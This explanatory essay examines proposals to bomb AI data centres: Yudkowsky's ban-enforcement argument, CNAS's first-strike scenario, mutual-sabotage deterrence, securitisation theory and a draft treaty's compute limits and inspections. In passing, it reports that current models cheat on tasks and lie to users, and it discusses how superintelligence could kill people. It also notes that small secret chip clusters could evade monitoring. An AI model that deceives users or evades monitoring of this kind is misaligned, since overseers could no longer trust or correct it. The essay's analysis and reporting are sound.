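# Calls for military action against data centres and chips in the public debate about AI

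## What is being proposed, by whom and against what

In March 2023 TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for about twenty years that AI far more capable than humans could kill everyone. He asked governments to agree to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems worldwide, to track the specialised chips needed for it, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement kept building. Other writers, with quite different fears, have since discussed military force against data centres and AI chips.

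The idea of military action against data centres returned to the headlines in September 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote on the technology site Futurism that Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, wanted the United States to prepare for attacks on Chinese data centres. TechRadar covered the same story under the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Both articles concern *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

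Yudkowsky and Stokes have little in common beyond the airstrike. Yudkowsky's ban would cover the United States as well as China and allow no exception for governments or militaries, because he thinks that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would kill its builders along with everyone else. By that logic, an American data centre that broke the ban would be as dangerous as a Chinese one, and he asked governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests". Stokes writes about such a conflict. He worries about a case in which China has artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, and the United States does not. His report lists loss of control over the technology as one of five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power, but he expects the United States to go on competing.

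The headlines also differ from the report itself. Stokes puts bombing last among his options and calls it the most dangerous. The report's summary recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene.

### Data centres, chips and training

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Many do routine work such as storing files and processing payments. Those built for AI hold large numbers of specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs perform many simple calculations at once, and engineers first designed them for video games. In the field, "compute" means both this processing power and the chips that supply it. CNAS (2025) wrote in an earlier report that the current path to more capable AI relies on amassing vast amounts of compute.

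Training is the stage at which an AI model acquires its abilities. Chips pass huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model, compare its predictions with the right answers, and adjust billions of internal numbers to make the next predictions slightly better. Training a leading model can take months, with thousands of chips working together. The result is a file of numbers, which anyone who holds it can copy. Running the finished model for users also takes chips, but that work is easy to divide among many sites.

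AI data centres have grown quickly in scale. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts the number of GPUs used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 25,000, and cites expert estimates that the number could reach millions by 2030. The largest AI sites now operating draw close to a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. American companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres, chips and computing power in 2026, according to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026).

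A government that wants to control AI has few targets other than data centres and chips. Algorithms spread through papers and the people who know them, and data costs almost nothing to copy. Compute is physical, and a site that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think states can probably monitor a good deal of one another's AI projects as long as the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, though they warn that this could change. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) A speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk about the US Department of Defense, was less optimistic, pointing out that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, whereas AGI needs compute, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the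 world already have.

The two judgements are compatible. An observer can find a large building full of chips without knowing whether they are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, and anyone who wanted to justify a strike would have to know that.

Governments can also track chips and block their sale. Chips are separate objects sold by only a few companies, so a regulator could in principle keep a register of them, which is roughly what Yudkowsky had in mind when he asked governments to track every GPU sold. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. A government can refuse a sale at each of these points, and the United States has done so. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), an analysis of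 Chinese industrial policy, finds that US-led export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment limit the compute available to Chinese developers, who must choose between better models now and resilience against sanctions later. But RAND also expects China to remain at least a close second, which suggests that such controls hinder China's AI development without stopping it.

A fixed limit on compute also becomes less effective as training methods improve, because the same chips can then produce a more capable model. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the legal limit to fall over the years as algorithms improved.

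Most measures that rely on these properties, such as export controls, registers and inspections, involve no violence. Proposals to use force concern what to do if a state refuses to comply, or if one state does not trust anyone else to restrain its rival.

### Who would use force, and on what authority

Statements about bombing data centres fall into five kinds: those about enforcing a ban, deterring a rival, striking a rival first, or threatening an enemy's economy in war, and private or joking calls for destruction. They differ in who would act, against whom, and by what right.

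Yudkowsky's article is the standard example of a proposal to enforce a ban. States that had joined a worldwide moratorium would act against a data centre in a country that defied it, citing the agreement as their authority. That claim to authority is weaker if the country never joined, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where the United States and China both hold vetoes. Without that approval, the enforcing states would have to argue that a training run abroad threatened their survival directly enough to justify force in self-defence. Supporters of a ban need not make force central to it. Barnett and Scher, who also want an international halt, focus on the technical, legal and institutional systems for monitoring and restricting AI, which they call an "Off Switch".

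Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by threatening harm or by making success look impossible. Its best-known version for AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their claim that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, and will use force to prevent this. They might launch cyberattacks on data centres, or kinetic strikes, which use weapons such as missiles or bombs to destroy the computing and energy infrastructure that training needs. Any great power, including the United States, might carry out or suffer such sabotage. The threat rests on each state's judgement of what its own security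 requires, not on a treaty, and it works best if nobody ever has to carry it out. Barnett and Scher, who plainly prefer an agreed halt, judge the risk of war to be high in such a world and low under a halt.

A first strike is one-sided, with one state attacking another to keep it from reaching AGI or to take away an AGI it already has. In the scenario Stokes considers, the United States would attack China on the authority of the American government's own decision about its security. Strategists call a strike pre-emptive if it is meant to forestall an attack believed to be imminent, and preventive if it is meant to stop a danger that may arise later. International lawyers who tolerate some pre-emptive strikes mostly reject preventive ones. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a reply in the Chinese state press, accused the think tank of floating a "preemptive strike".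 But an attack on a country that has not yet built AGI, which is among Stokes's options, fits the preventive description much better.

Threats against data centres in an ordinary war do not depend on any theory about AI. In March 2026 Iran, then fighting the United States, struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. A state at war attacks data centres because they support the enemy's economy or serve its armed forces, and it claims the authority of the laws of war, which allow attacks on military objectives and forbid them on civilian ones. The Iranian strikes showed that missiles can interrupt a service, and TechRadar took them as a sign that bombing is "fairly effective" at neutralising AI systems. They did not test whether bombing could keep a large country from developing AGI, which was not Iran's aim.

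Private and joking calls come from people without government backing. LessWrong, an online forum where many of the early arguments about AI risk took shape, carries Yudkowsky's article under its original title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One reader replied that if the risk of disaster were about 1%, nearly everyone would agree the proposals were deranged, but that at 50% or more "we all become Butlerian Jihadists", a reference to the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. The remark is half a joke and includes no target or plan, but it makes a fair point that people's views of the proposals depend heavily on how likely they think disaster is.

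Someone who acted on such talk would commit private violence, meaning violence by individuals or groups without any government's authority. State force is violence that a government orders, and it may be lawful or unlawful. Even a government that bombs a data centre illegally has a chain of command, and other states can negotiate with it or retaliate. Global Times ignored this difference when it called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The opposite mistake is to read a proposal for state force as permission for anyone to act. Yudkowsky's proposal leaves airstrikes to governments, after diplomacy has produced a ban, and gives private individuals no authority to attack a building.

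### From describing a strike to demanding one

Within each of these kinds, an author may commit to very little or to a great deal. The least committal statements describe an option. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, says that if other measures fail, "some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters". On its face, this is a forecast about unnamed leaders. A commenter quoted the sentence under *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The commenter welcomed its candour but complained that the document kept presenting what its authors wanted as something bound to happen, like a self-fulfilling prophecy. This complaint is strongest in the case of deterrence, because a threat has to be believed to work, and a confident prediction that states will attack data centres makes the threat easier to believe.

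Planning goes a step further. It includes the scenario exercise that CNAS recommends and a proposal Stokes made at an online event a week after the report came out. He said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Armed forces plan for many wars that their governments hope never to fight, but that may not reassure a rival that learns of the plans.

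Yudkowsky wanted governments to threaten force and to use it only if a country built a data centre in defiance of the moratorium. He did not call for any particular strike in 2023, when there was no moratorium to defy. He did want governments to close the large GPU clusters immediately, including their own.

None of these authors demands a strike now. The clearest such demand is in a TechRadar headline, which attributed the words "Bomb Chinese data centers" to a man who had listed bombing as a last resort. The article itself quotes his warning about escalation.

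### Dates

Yudkowsky's article appeared in March 2023 and soon came up at a White House press briefing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, and that May Barnett and Scher compared an agreed halt with a world of mutual sabotage. Iran bombed the Amazon data centres in March 2026. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS released its report on 27 August, and the headlines about bombing China began in early September. Global Times responded that month, shortly before American and Chinese leaders were due to discuss AI again in Washington.

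## How a danger comes to justify exceptional measures

Bombing another country's buildings in peacetime breaks rules that governments normally say they accept. Anyone who proposes it has to justify breaking those rules, nearly always by arguing that somebody's survival is at stake. Political scientists study such arguments as securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures against it.

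Ole Wæver, then at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, proposed the idea in a 1989 working paper. He, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed it into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Wæver drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe them, as when they marry by saying "I do" at a wedding. Wæver thought that a leader who calls an issue a security threat also does something by speaking, because the leader moves the issue into a category in which the state claims a right to use any means available.

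Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, gives the example of road accidents, which governments treat as an ordinary policy matter even though they kill far more people each year than terrorists do. Since September 2001, governments have cited terrorism to justify wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

### From a warning to an emergency

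The sequence that Buzan and his co-authors describe starts with an influential speaker, usually a minister or another member of the elite, though they also counted lobbyists and pressure groups. The speaker names something with a legitimate claim to survive, called the referent object. This is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or an animal species. The speaker says that a danger threatens its existence, that action is urgent, and that the usual rules are inadequate. The speaker then asks for measures outside normal politics, such as secrecy, special powers or force. This is a "securitising move". The issue is securitised only when the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the measures.

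Yudkowsky's TIME article follows nearly the whole sequence. He held no office, so his standing came from two decades of work on the subject and from publication in TIME. His referent object was everyone on Earth, and the danger was superintelligence. He conveyed urgency by asking governments to close the large chip clusters immediately. The measures, a worldwide moratorium backed by airstrikes, went well beyond normal politics. The article came up at a White House press briefing, but no government adopted the moratorium, so in the theory's terms he made a securitising move but did not securitise AI.

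That verdict depends on what counts as acceptance. In *'Securitization' revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) survey the research and find the 1998 test vague, because it requires only that a claim gain enough "resonance" for someone to be able to defend emergency measures. Yudkowsky may have partly succeeded by that standard, since think tanks and a former official now discuss strikes on data centres in public. However, nobody has shown that they do so because of him, and they mostly have in mind the rivalry between states that he asked governments to set aside. He did not meet the stricter test that one researcher applied to drug and people trafficking in Central Asia, which requires policy to have changed.

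Wæver once wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", which gives the audience no role. Thierry Balzacq objected in 2005 that a speaker has to persuade people, and that success depends on the listeners, the situation and the speaker's own power. Few researchers would now ignore these circumstances, but a theory that depends so much on them predicts much less from the words alone.

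Several audiences can also be involved, and they may disagree. Balzacq and colleagues cite a study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win over the public, but Parliament formally consented and the invasion went ahead. They call the audience whose consent empowers someone to act the "enabling audience". For attacks on data centres, the size of this audience varies greatly between proposals. A worldwide ban needs many governments to agree, while the American first strike that Stokes considers might need only a president and a few advisers. Public hostility could therefore defeat the ban but do little to prevent the strike.

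### Threats and risks in American documents

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) made the fullest attempt to find this kind of language in the American debate. They collected 25 "speech acts", meaning documents and public statements by people or bodies with authority or influence. These came from US government institutions, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and the New York Times). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "security", "threat" and "regulation", taking most of the codes from the theory and adding others after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

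They looked for two kinds of security language. Speakers using threat-based language say that an enemy or some other direct danger puts survival at stake, and they call for urgent, exceptional action. Speakers using risk-based language say that certain conditions could lead to harm later, often without an enemy, and they call for precautions such as monitoring, safety margins and regulation. In ordinary politics, by contrast, people weigh an issue against other things they value. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, fitted ordinary politics better than either kind of security language.

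The table gives the number of times that some of the main codes appeared together.

| | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarisation | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

Almost a quarter of the "threat" codings coincided with "security", against about an eighth of the "risk" codings. "Security" coincided with "risk" more often in absolute terms, but only because "risk" appeared 1,135 times in all and "threat" 383 times. "Regulation" coincided more with "risk" on both measures, appearing with about 6% of "risk" codings and under 2% of "threat" codings. These figures are rough, but they fit the paper's interpretation that writers tend to go on to regulation when they speak of risks, but mostly not when they speak of threats.

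The contrast is clearer between individual documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarisation" 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarisation" 10.67%, and the report contained 696 references to China. In a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, "militarisation" made up 43.7%.

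Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mandate shapes how it talks, so a security commission describes threats while the White House describes risks to manage. They also consider whether the party in power explains the difference, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call the evidence inconclusive. The two explanations are hard to separate with so few documents. For example, the security commission's report and the research service's were both about national security, and both appeared under Trump.

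The counts cannot show how common security talk about AI is in general. The documents came from searches of government websites for texts that dealt with AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so "security" and "risk" were always likely to rank highest. Pooled totals also give a long report far more weight than a short statement, and the article does not report whether a second person coding the same texts would have reached similar numbers. Even so, most of the field does not publish such counts. Baele and Thomson note in their textbook chapter, *Securitization Theory*, that researchers hardly ever explain how they chose their speeches and that only a handful have used quantitative methods. The larger limit is that a tally of codes cannot show whether anyone was persuaded, and persuasion is what turns a securitising move into a securitisation.

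Vocabulary can mislead even about what a speaker meant. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI researchers and company heads, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat-based because it concerns extinction, treats the matter as urgent and puts AI beside dangers that have led to exceptional measures in the past. But the statement uses the word "risk" twice, never uses "threat", and names no enemy or measure. It could just as well be classed as risk-based, and signing it did not mean agreeing to an airstrike.

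The table shows that "militarisation" and "catastrophic" never appeared together in the texts discussed, which date from 2024 or earlier. Those texts treated catastrophe and military rivalry as separate subjects, at least within individual passages, whereas people who propose to bomb data centres bring the two together.

### Humanity in danger, or one nation

Most of the technical and scientific texts in the study presented humanity as the thing in need of protection. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, use the term macrosecuritisation for securitisation on behalf of humanity or another collective larger than a state. It is harder to achieve than national securitisation. States easily cast one another as threats, but a speaker for humanity has trouble finding an audience. There is no world government to persuade, so in practice the great powers have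 to agree.

The study's clearest cases are three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, issued in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. The Beijing statement warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" and recommends international governance as part of the remedy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, described the danger in national terms in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the essay, the "free world", represented by the United States, needs protection from rivals such as China.

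Either belief can lead to a proposal to bomb a data centre, but the two would otherwise lead to opposite policies. Someone who wants everyone to stop, as Yudkowsky does, needs the rival's cooperation, because each country would have to let the other check that it had stopped. Someone who fears that China will reach AGI first has reason to speed up American work. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. For people who think this way, a strike would slow the rival while their own side carried on. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention such a strike as the extreme result of national securitisation, since other countries might have an incentive to pre-emptively attack the data centres of a country that came close to a transformative AI system.

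Both groups could target the same building. After the attack, the first group would have to keep America's own training runs shut down, while the second would want to speed them up.

Past attempts to treat a danger as humanity's common problem have mostly lost out to national rivalry. Nathan Sears argued in a 2023 doctoral thesis that great powers put their own security and strength ahead of humanity's survival whenever the national view of a danger prevails. The forum post *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* summarises a later article that builds on Sears's argument and applies it to nuclear weapons. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered all of humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures, as they now do about AI. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, adds that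 national security and humanity's survival are often intertwined, because a state that neglects humanity's survival also undermines its own.

Measures a country takes in its own interest can sometimes serve everyone. A government that forces its AI companies to guard their models against Chinese theft also keeps those models from criminals. States gave up their biological weapons programmes out of national self-interest, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recall, and only afterwards negotiated the treaty that bans such weapons. But neither measure harmed a rival in a way likely to provoke retaliation. It is hard to see how attacking a rival's data centres could prepare the way for a treaty as giving up biological weapons did.

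### Why most alarms do not end in force

Securitisation theory sets aside the question of whether a danger is real. In a passage quoted in E-IR's *Conceptualizing Security*, Wæver called the security character of an issue a quality "not of threats but of their handling". Realists, who explain world politics by the power and interests of states, object that some things are dangerous in themselves and that states respond to them for that reason.

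Covid-19 offers evidence for both sides. Baele and Thomson treat it as a textbook case of securitisation. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron declared France "at war" and Boris Johnson spoke of a national "fight back", and their governments imposed measures without precedent in peacetime. Sweden faced the same virus but avoided the language of war and relied more on individual responsibility, so the danger alone did not determine the response. On the other hand, many governments took drastic steps within weeks of each other because people were dying, and a theory based only on speeches leaves out this most important part of the explanation.

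The objection matters even more for AI because nobody can observe an extinction in advance, whereas officials could count deaths from the virus. Yudkowsky's article follows the steps of securitisation, but a correct warning of an emergency would follow the same steps, so this is not evidence that he is wrong.

The theory also does not explain well what happens after an audience has accepted a threat. Researchers have applied it to migration, religion, climate change, HIV/AIDS and several epidemics, and in most of these cases governments did not go to war. When President Obama made Ebola a national security priority in 2014, he sent soldiers to West Africa under a general's command, but their job was to organise logistics for the civilian effort. Governments responded to Covid-19 with curfews and lockdowns. Calls to treat climate change as a security threat have multiplied since the 1990s,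 but no state has bombed another's power stations to cut emissions.

Research cannot show how often securitising moves lead to force. Balzacq and colleagues point out that researchers have concentrated on successful cases, so failed attempts are missing from the record. Iraq in 2003 differed from a virus or a warming climate because it had a hostile government and alleged weapons that an army could look for. AI resembles Iraq in this respect because its data centres have physical locations and owners. This makes force an obvious option to anyone already convinced of the danger, whether or not it would work.

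A rival explanation, which needs no theory of language, is that people who propose airstrikes may simply have estimated the danger and concluded that it justifies military action. Someone who sincerely believes that a training run will probably kill everyone may see even a war as the smaller loss. The LessWrong reader whose verdict on Yudkowsky's proposals depended on the odds of disaster was reasoning this way. The explanation also accounts for why Yudkowsky would close American clusters along with foreign ones, which someone using alarm to gain an advantage for his own country would hardly suggest.

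But a person's estimate of the danger does not determine which measure he proposes. Barnett and Scher share Yudkowsky's fear and his aim, yet they do not make force central. Differences in estimates also do not explain the differences between institutions in the American documents, unless security commissions happen to employ the people with the most pessimistic estimates. The two explanations are compatible if they address different questions. A person's estimate explains much of why he makes a proposal, while securitisation better explains why some audiences take it up and others do not.

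### Returning an issue to ordinary politics

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde preferred desecuritisation, the reverse process, in which an issue leaves emergency mode and returns to normal political bargaining. They called it the "optimal long range option". Wæver later justified this preference by arguing that securitisation has anti-democratic effects and tends to feed conflict and escalation. Part of the problem is the security dilemma. When one state arms or prepares for its own protection, others cannot tell whether it means to attack, and their precautions leave everyone less safe.

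Urgency also narrows debate before any emergency measure exists. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, studied 31 texts on AI by prominent technology commentators, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. They classed 13 as enthusiastic, 10 as catastrophist, 5 as critical of both camps and 3 as mixed. They concluded that assumptions about time in this debate leave less room for democratic intervention. They chose the texts by hand, so the finding holds for a small, very visible group of authors.

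Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to handle AI through risk management and, in the long run, as ordinary policy. They argue that talk of threats keeps up a sense of permanent crisis, lets states bypass normal decision-making and draws resources away from other needs. Risk language also has drawbacks, since it can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to police themselves. They still prefer it, because states can acknowledge a serious risk without naming an enemy, which makes agreements easier to reach. Their model is the regulation of medicines and aircraft. Biden's executive order, for instance, required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and test results.

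They argue for this preference, but their data could not establish it, because the 25 texts show how people talked and the study did not compare the results of policies. Ordinary policy is also easy to undo, as when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Some critics of the Copenhagen School think that a real emergency deserves emergency treatment. Several say so about climate change, and the political theorist Rita Floyd has tried to set out the conditions under which securitisation would be morally right. If the danger from AI is as great and as close as Yudkowsky believes, ordinary bargaining may be too slow.

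Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that ordinary politics has a limit. They write that reporting rules fit within it, but that having a government or an international agency register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would probably require securitisation first. A worldwide ban on training such systems would go further, even if no one proposed enforcing it by force.

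## Force as the enforcement of an international ban

In a 2023 article in TIME, Yudkowsky proposed using force to uphold an international AI ban. The airstrike on a data centre takes up only half a sentence, but it is the last step of an argument. He argues that superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone, and that only a ban without exceptions can keep someone from building it. In his view, the ban must be enforced even against countries that never joined, so governments must accept some risk of war. Rejecting the airstrike therefore means disputing at least one of these steps.

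### The argument of 2023

Yudkowsky allows that people could survive the creation of something much more intelligent than humans. In a passage that Futurism quotes, he writes that this would take preparation and new scientific insights, and probably AI that does not consist of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". Engineers can print out all of a model's internal numbers and still not know what goals the system will pursue.

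His other reason was that engineers usually learn from failures and try again, but nobody would be left to learn from this one. He added that AI research did not meet even the standards engineers apply to a bridge. More than sixty years passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023, and he thought making superintelligence safe could take at least half as long. He therefore dismissed the six-month pause just requested in an open letter.

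Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the same case with later evidence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty. They point out that current models cheat on tasks and lie to users even though their developers try to prevent it. They argue that a superintelligence might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal unrelated to human survival.

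The misbehaviour of current models is good evidence that developers do not fully control them, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, a claim nobody can test safely. Informed people disagree widely about that risk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, put the chance at 20%, while Yudkowsky wrote that everyone will die.

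Advocates of the ban argue against exceptions because it does not matter who builds a system that kills everyone. Yudkowsky considered exempting systems trained only on problems in biology and never on text from the internet, but said he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but no other country had to, they estimated that the next country might catch up in a couple of years. They were estimating the time needed to reach the existing frontier, and they admit that nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

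Someone who accepts the earlier steps of the argument will find the steps about enforcement hard to reject, since a ban that all its members obey still fails if an outsider collects enough chips. The final step differs because it weighs one possible disaster against another. Yudkowsky took this step when he asked governments to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear war.

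In that sentence, Yudkowsky also asks nuclear-armed allies to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. The only attack he describes is an airstrike on a data centre, and the nuclear risk is that the country that owns it may retaliate with nuclear weapons. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* misread this as a call to threaten countries with nuclear weapons. But a ban without exceptions does apply to nuclear powers, and under Yudkowsky's ranking, the threat of nuclear retaliation would not be a sufficient reason to leave their data centres alone.

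Some readers accused Eliezer Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He replied on Twitter, where he also wrote the clarifying notes that LessWrong added to its copy of his TIME article. He said George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to acknowledge in his writing that politics rests on force. Orwell thought totalitarian governments won support for brutal policies by describing them in vague language. On this view, a writer who demands a worldwide ban without saying what happens to violators is hiding part of what the ban would involve.

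### The book and the draft treaty

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, as Scher and colleagues quote it, covers only AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Yudkowsky had not softened his remedy since 2023. In a New York Times interview reported by The Decoder, he called anything other than a global shutdown "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". He considered some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better than the rest of the industry and OpenAI's management noticeably worse, but wanted the law to treat them all alike.

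*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to supply the definitions, limits and inspectors that a ban needs. It borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI draft of November 2025 is far more detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Barnett and Scher, who wrote it with two colleagues, had mentioned enforcement mostly in general terms in their research agenda six months earlier. In the draft, they gave force its own article and called the resulting deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement".

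The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. The main limits apply to the computation used in a training run, which the draft measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform. Members would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

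The upper limit is below the training compute that developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they call their numbers guesses.

A limit on unmonitored chips supports the limit on training. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a declared facility. At a realistic but optimistic rate, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Someone with 16 unregistered chips could therefore secretly complete a training run of 10^22 operations in about a week, but a forbidden run of 10^24 would take about two years.

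Better training methods would weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would reach the level that previously took 2.7 × 10^25. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. The team admits that banning research is normally a bad idea, but sees no other way to keep ordinary computers from eventually becoming dangerous.

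Members would have 120 days to find their chip clusters, register them and move them into declared sites. Inspectors there could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check the declaration. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would hinder training but still allow finished models to run, because training needs much faster connections. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

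Finding undeclared chips is harder. The team thinks that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are difficult to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects real difficulty below 100. The legal limit is 16, well below the size that satellites and power records are likely to reveal, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, mandatory reporting, interviews and whistleblowers. Members would offer whistleblowers asylum.

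The evidence for deciding whether to use force would be best for the largest sites and worst for a small, secret project using improved methods. The rest of the treaty is also least able to stop such a project.

### The steps before force

Under the draft, a member that suspects a violation would first notify the state concerned, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the matter would go to the Executive Council, which could order a challenge inspection. The suspected state would then have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

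Protective Actions range from cyber operations and the seizure of chips to military attacks on AI hardware. The draft treaty allows them when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty or is about to start. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and it must minimise harm to civilians where practical. Other members promise not to retaliate.

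The draft is more careful here than one sentence in a magazine could be, but it leaves more room for force than the list of prior steps suggests. Members may skip those steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a government that believes a dangerous training run is under way will nearly always think that time is short. The Council may recommend an attack, but a member does not need its permission. Under the definitions, any unauthorised AI development above the limits is also presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. On paper, other countries could therefore bomb a country for secretly training a model no larger than DeepSeek-V3, subject only to the requirement of proportionality.

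The Council acts by consensus, and the article that creates it makes no exception for a member under suspicion. China could therefore veto a challenge inspection in China, and the United States could veto a finding that an American airstrike had been unnecessary. Each would run its own intelligence effort, so neither would depend on the Council for information. But if the two founders accused each other, the draft's legal procedure would stop working, and each would have to rely on its own judgement and weapons.

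A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked after leaving if it resumed dangerous work. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. Scher and colleagues say their conditions are stricter than any they could readily find in past withdrawal clauses.

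They do not expect any government to sign soon, and write that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to do so. They outline six stages, starting with a joint declaration and a secure line between officials, followed by yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The ban comes only at the fourth stage.

### When would a strike be worth the risk?

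The treaty could be well designed and a particular strike could still be a mistake. One way to test it is to compare expected losses, which means multiplying the size of each loss by its probability. A strike is justified only if

(fall in the probability of catastrophe) × (loss from catastrophe) > (probability of war) × (loss from war).

The first term, the fall in the probability of catastrophe, is the hardest to estimate. It is the product of three probabilities: that the intelligence is right about what the site is doing, that the system being trained there would kill everyone if nobody stopped it, and that the strike would prevent that outcome. A delay counts only to the extent that someone uses the time to remove the danger.

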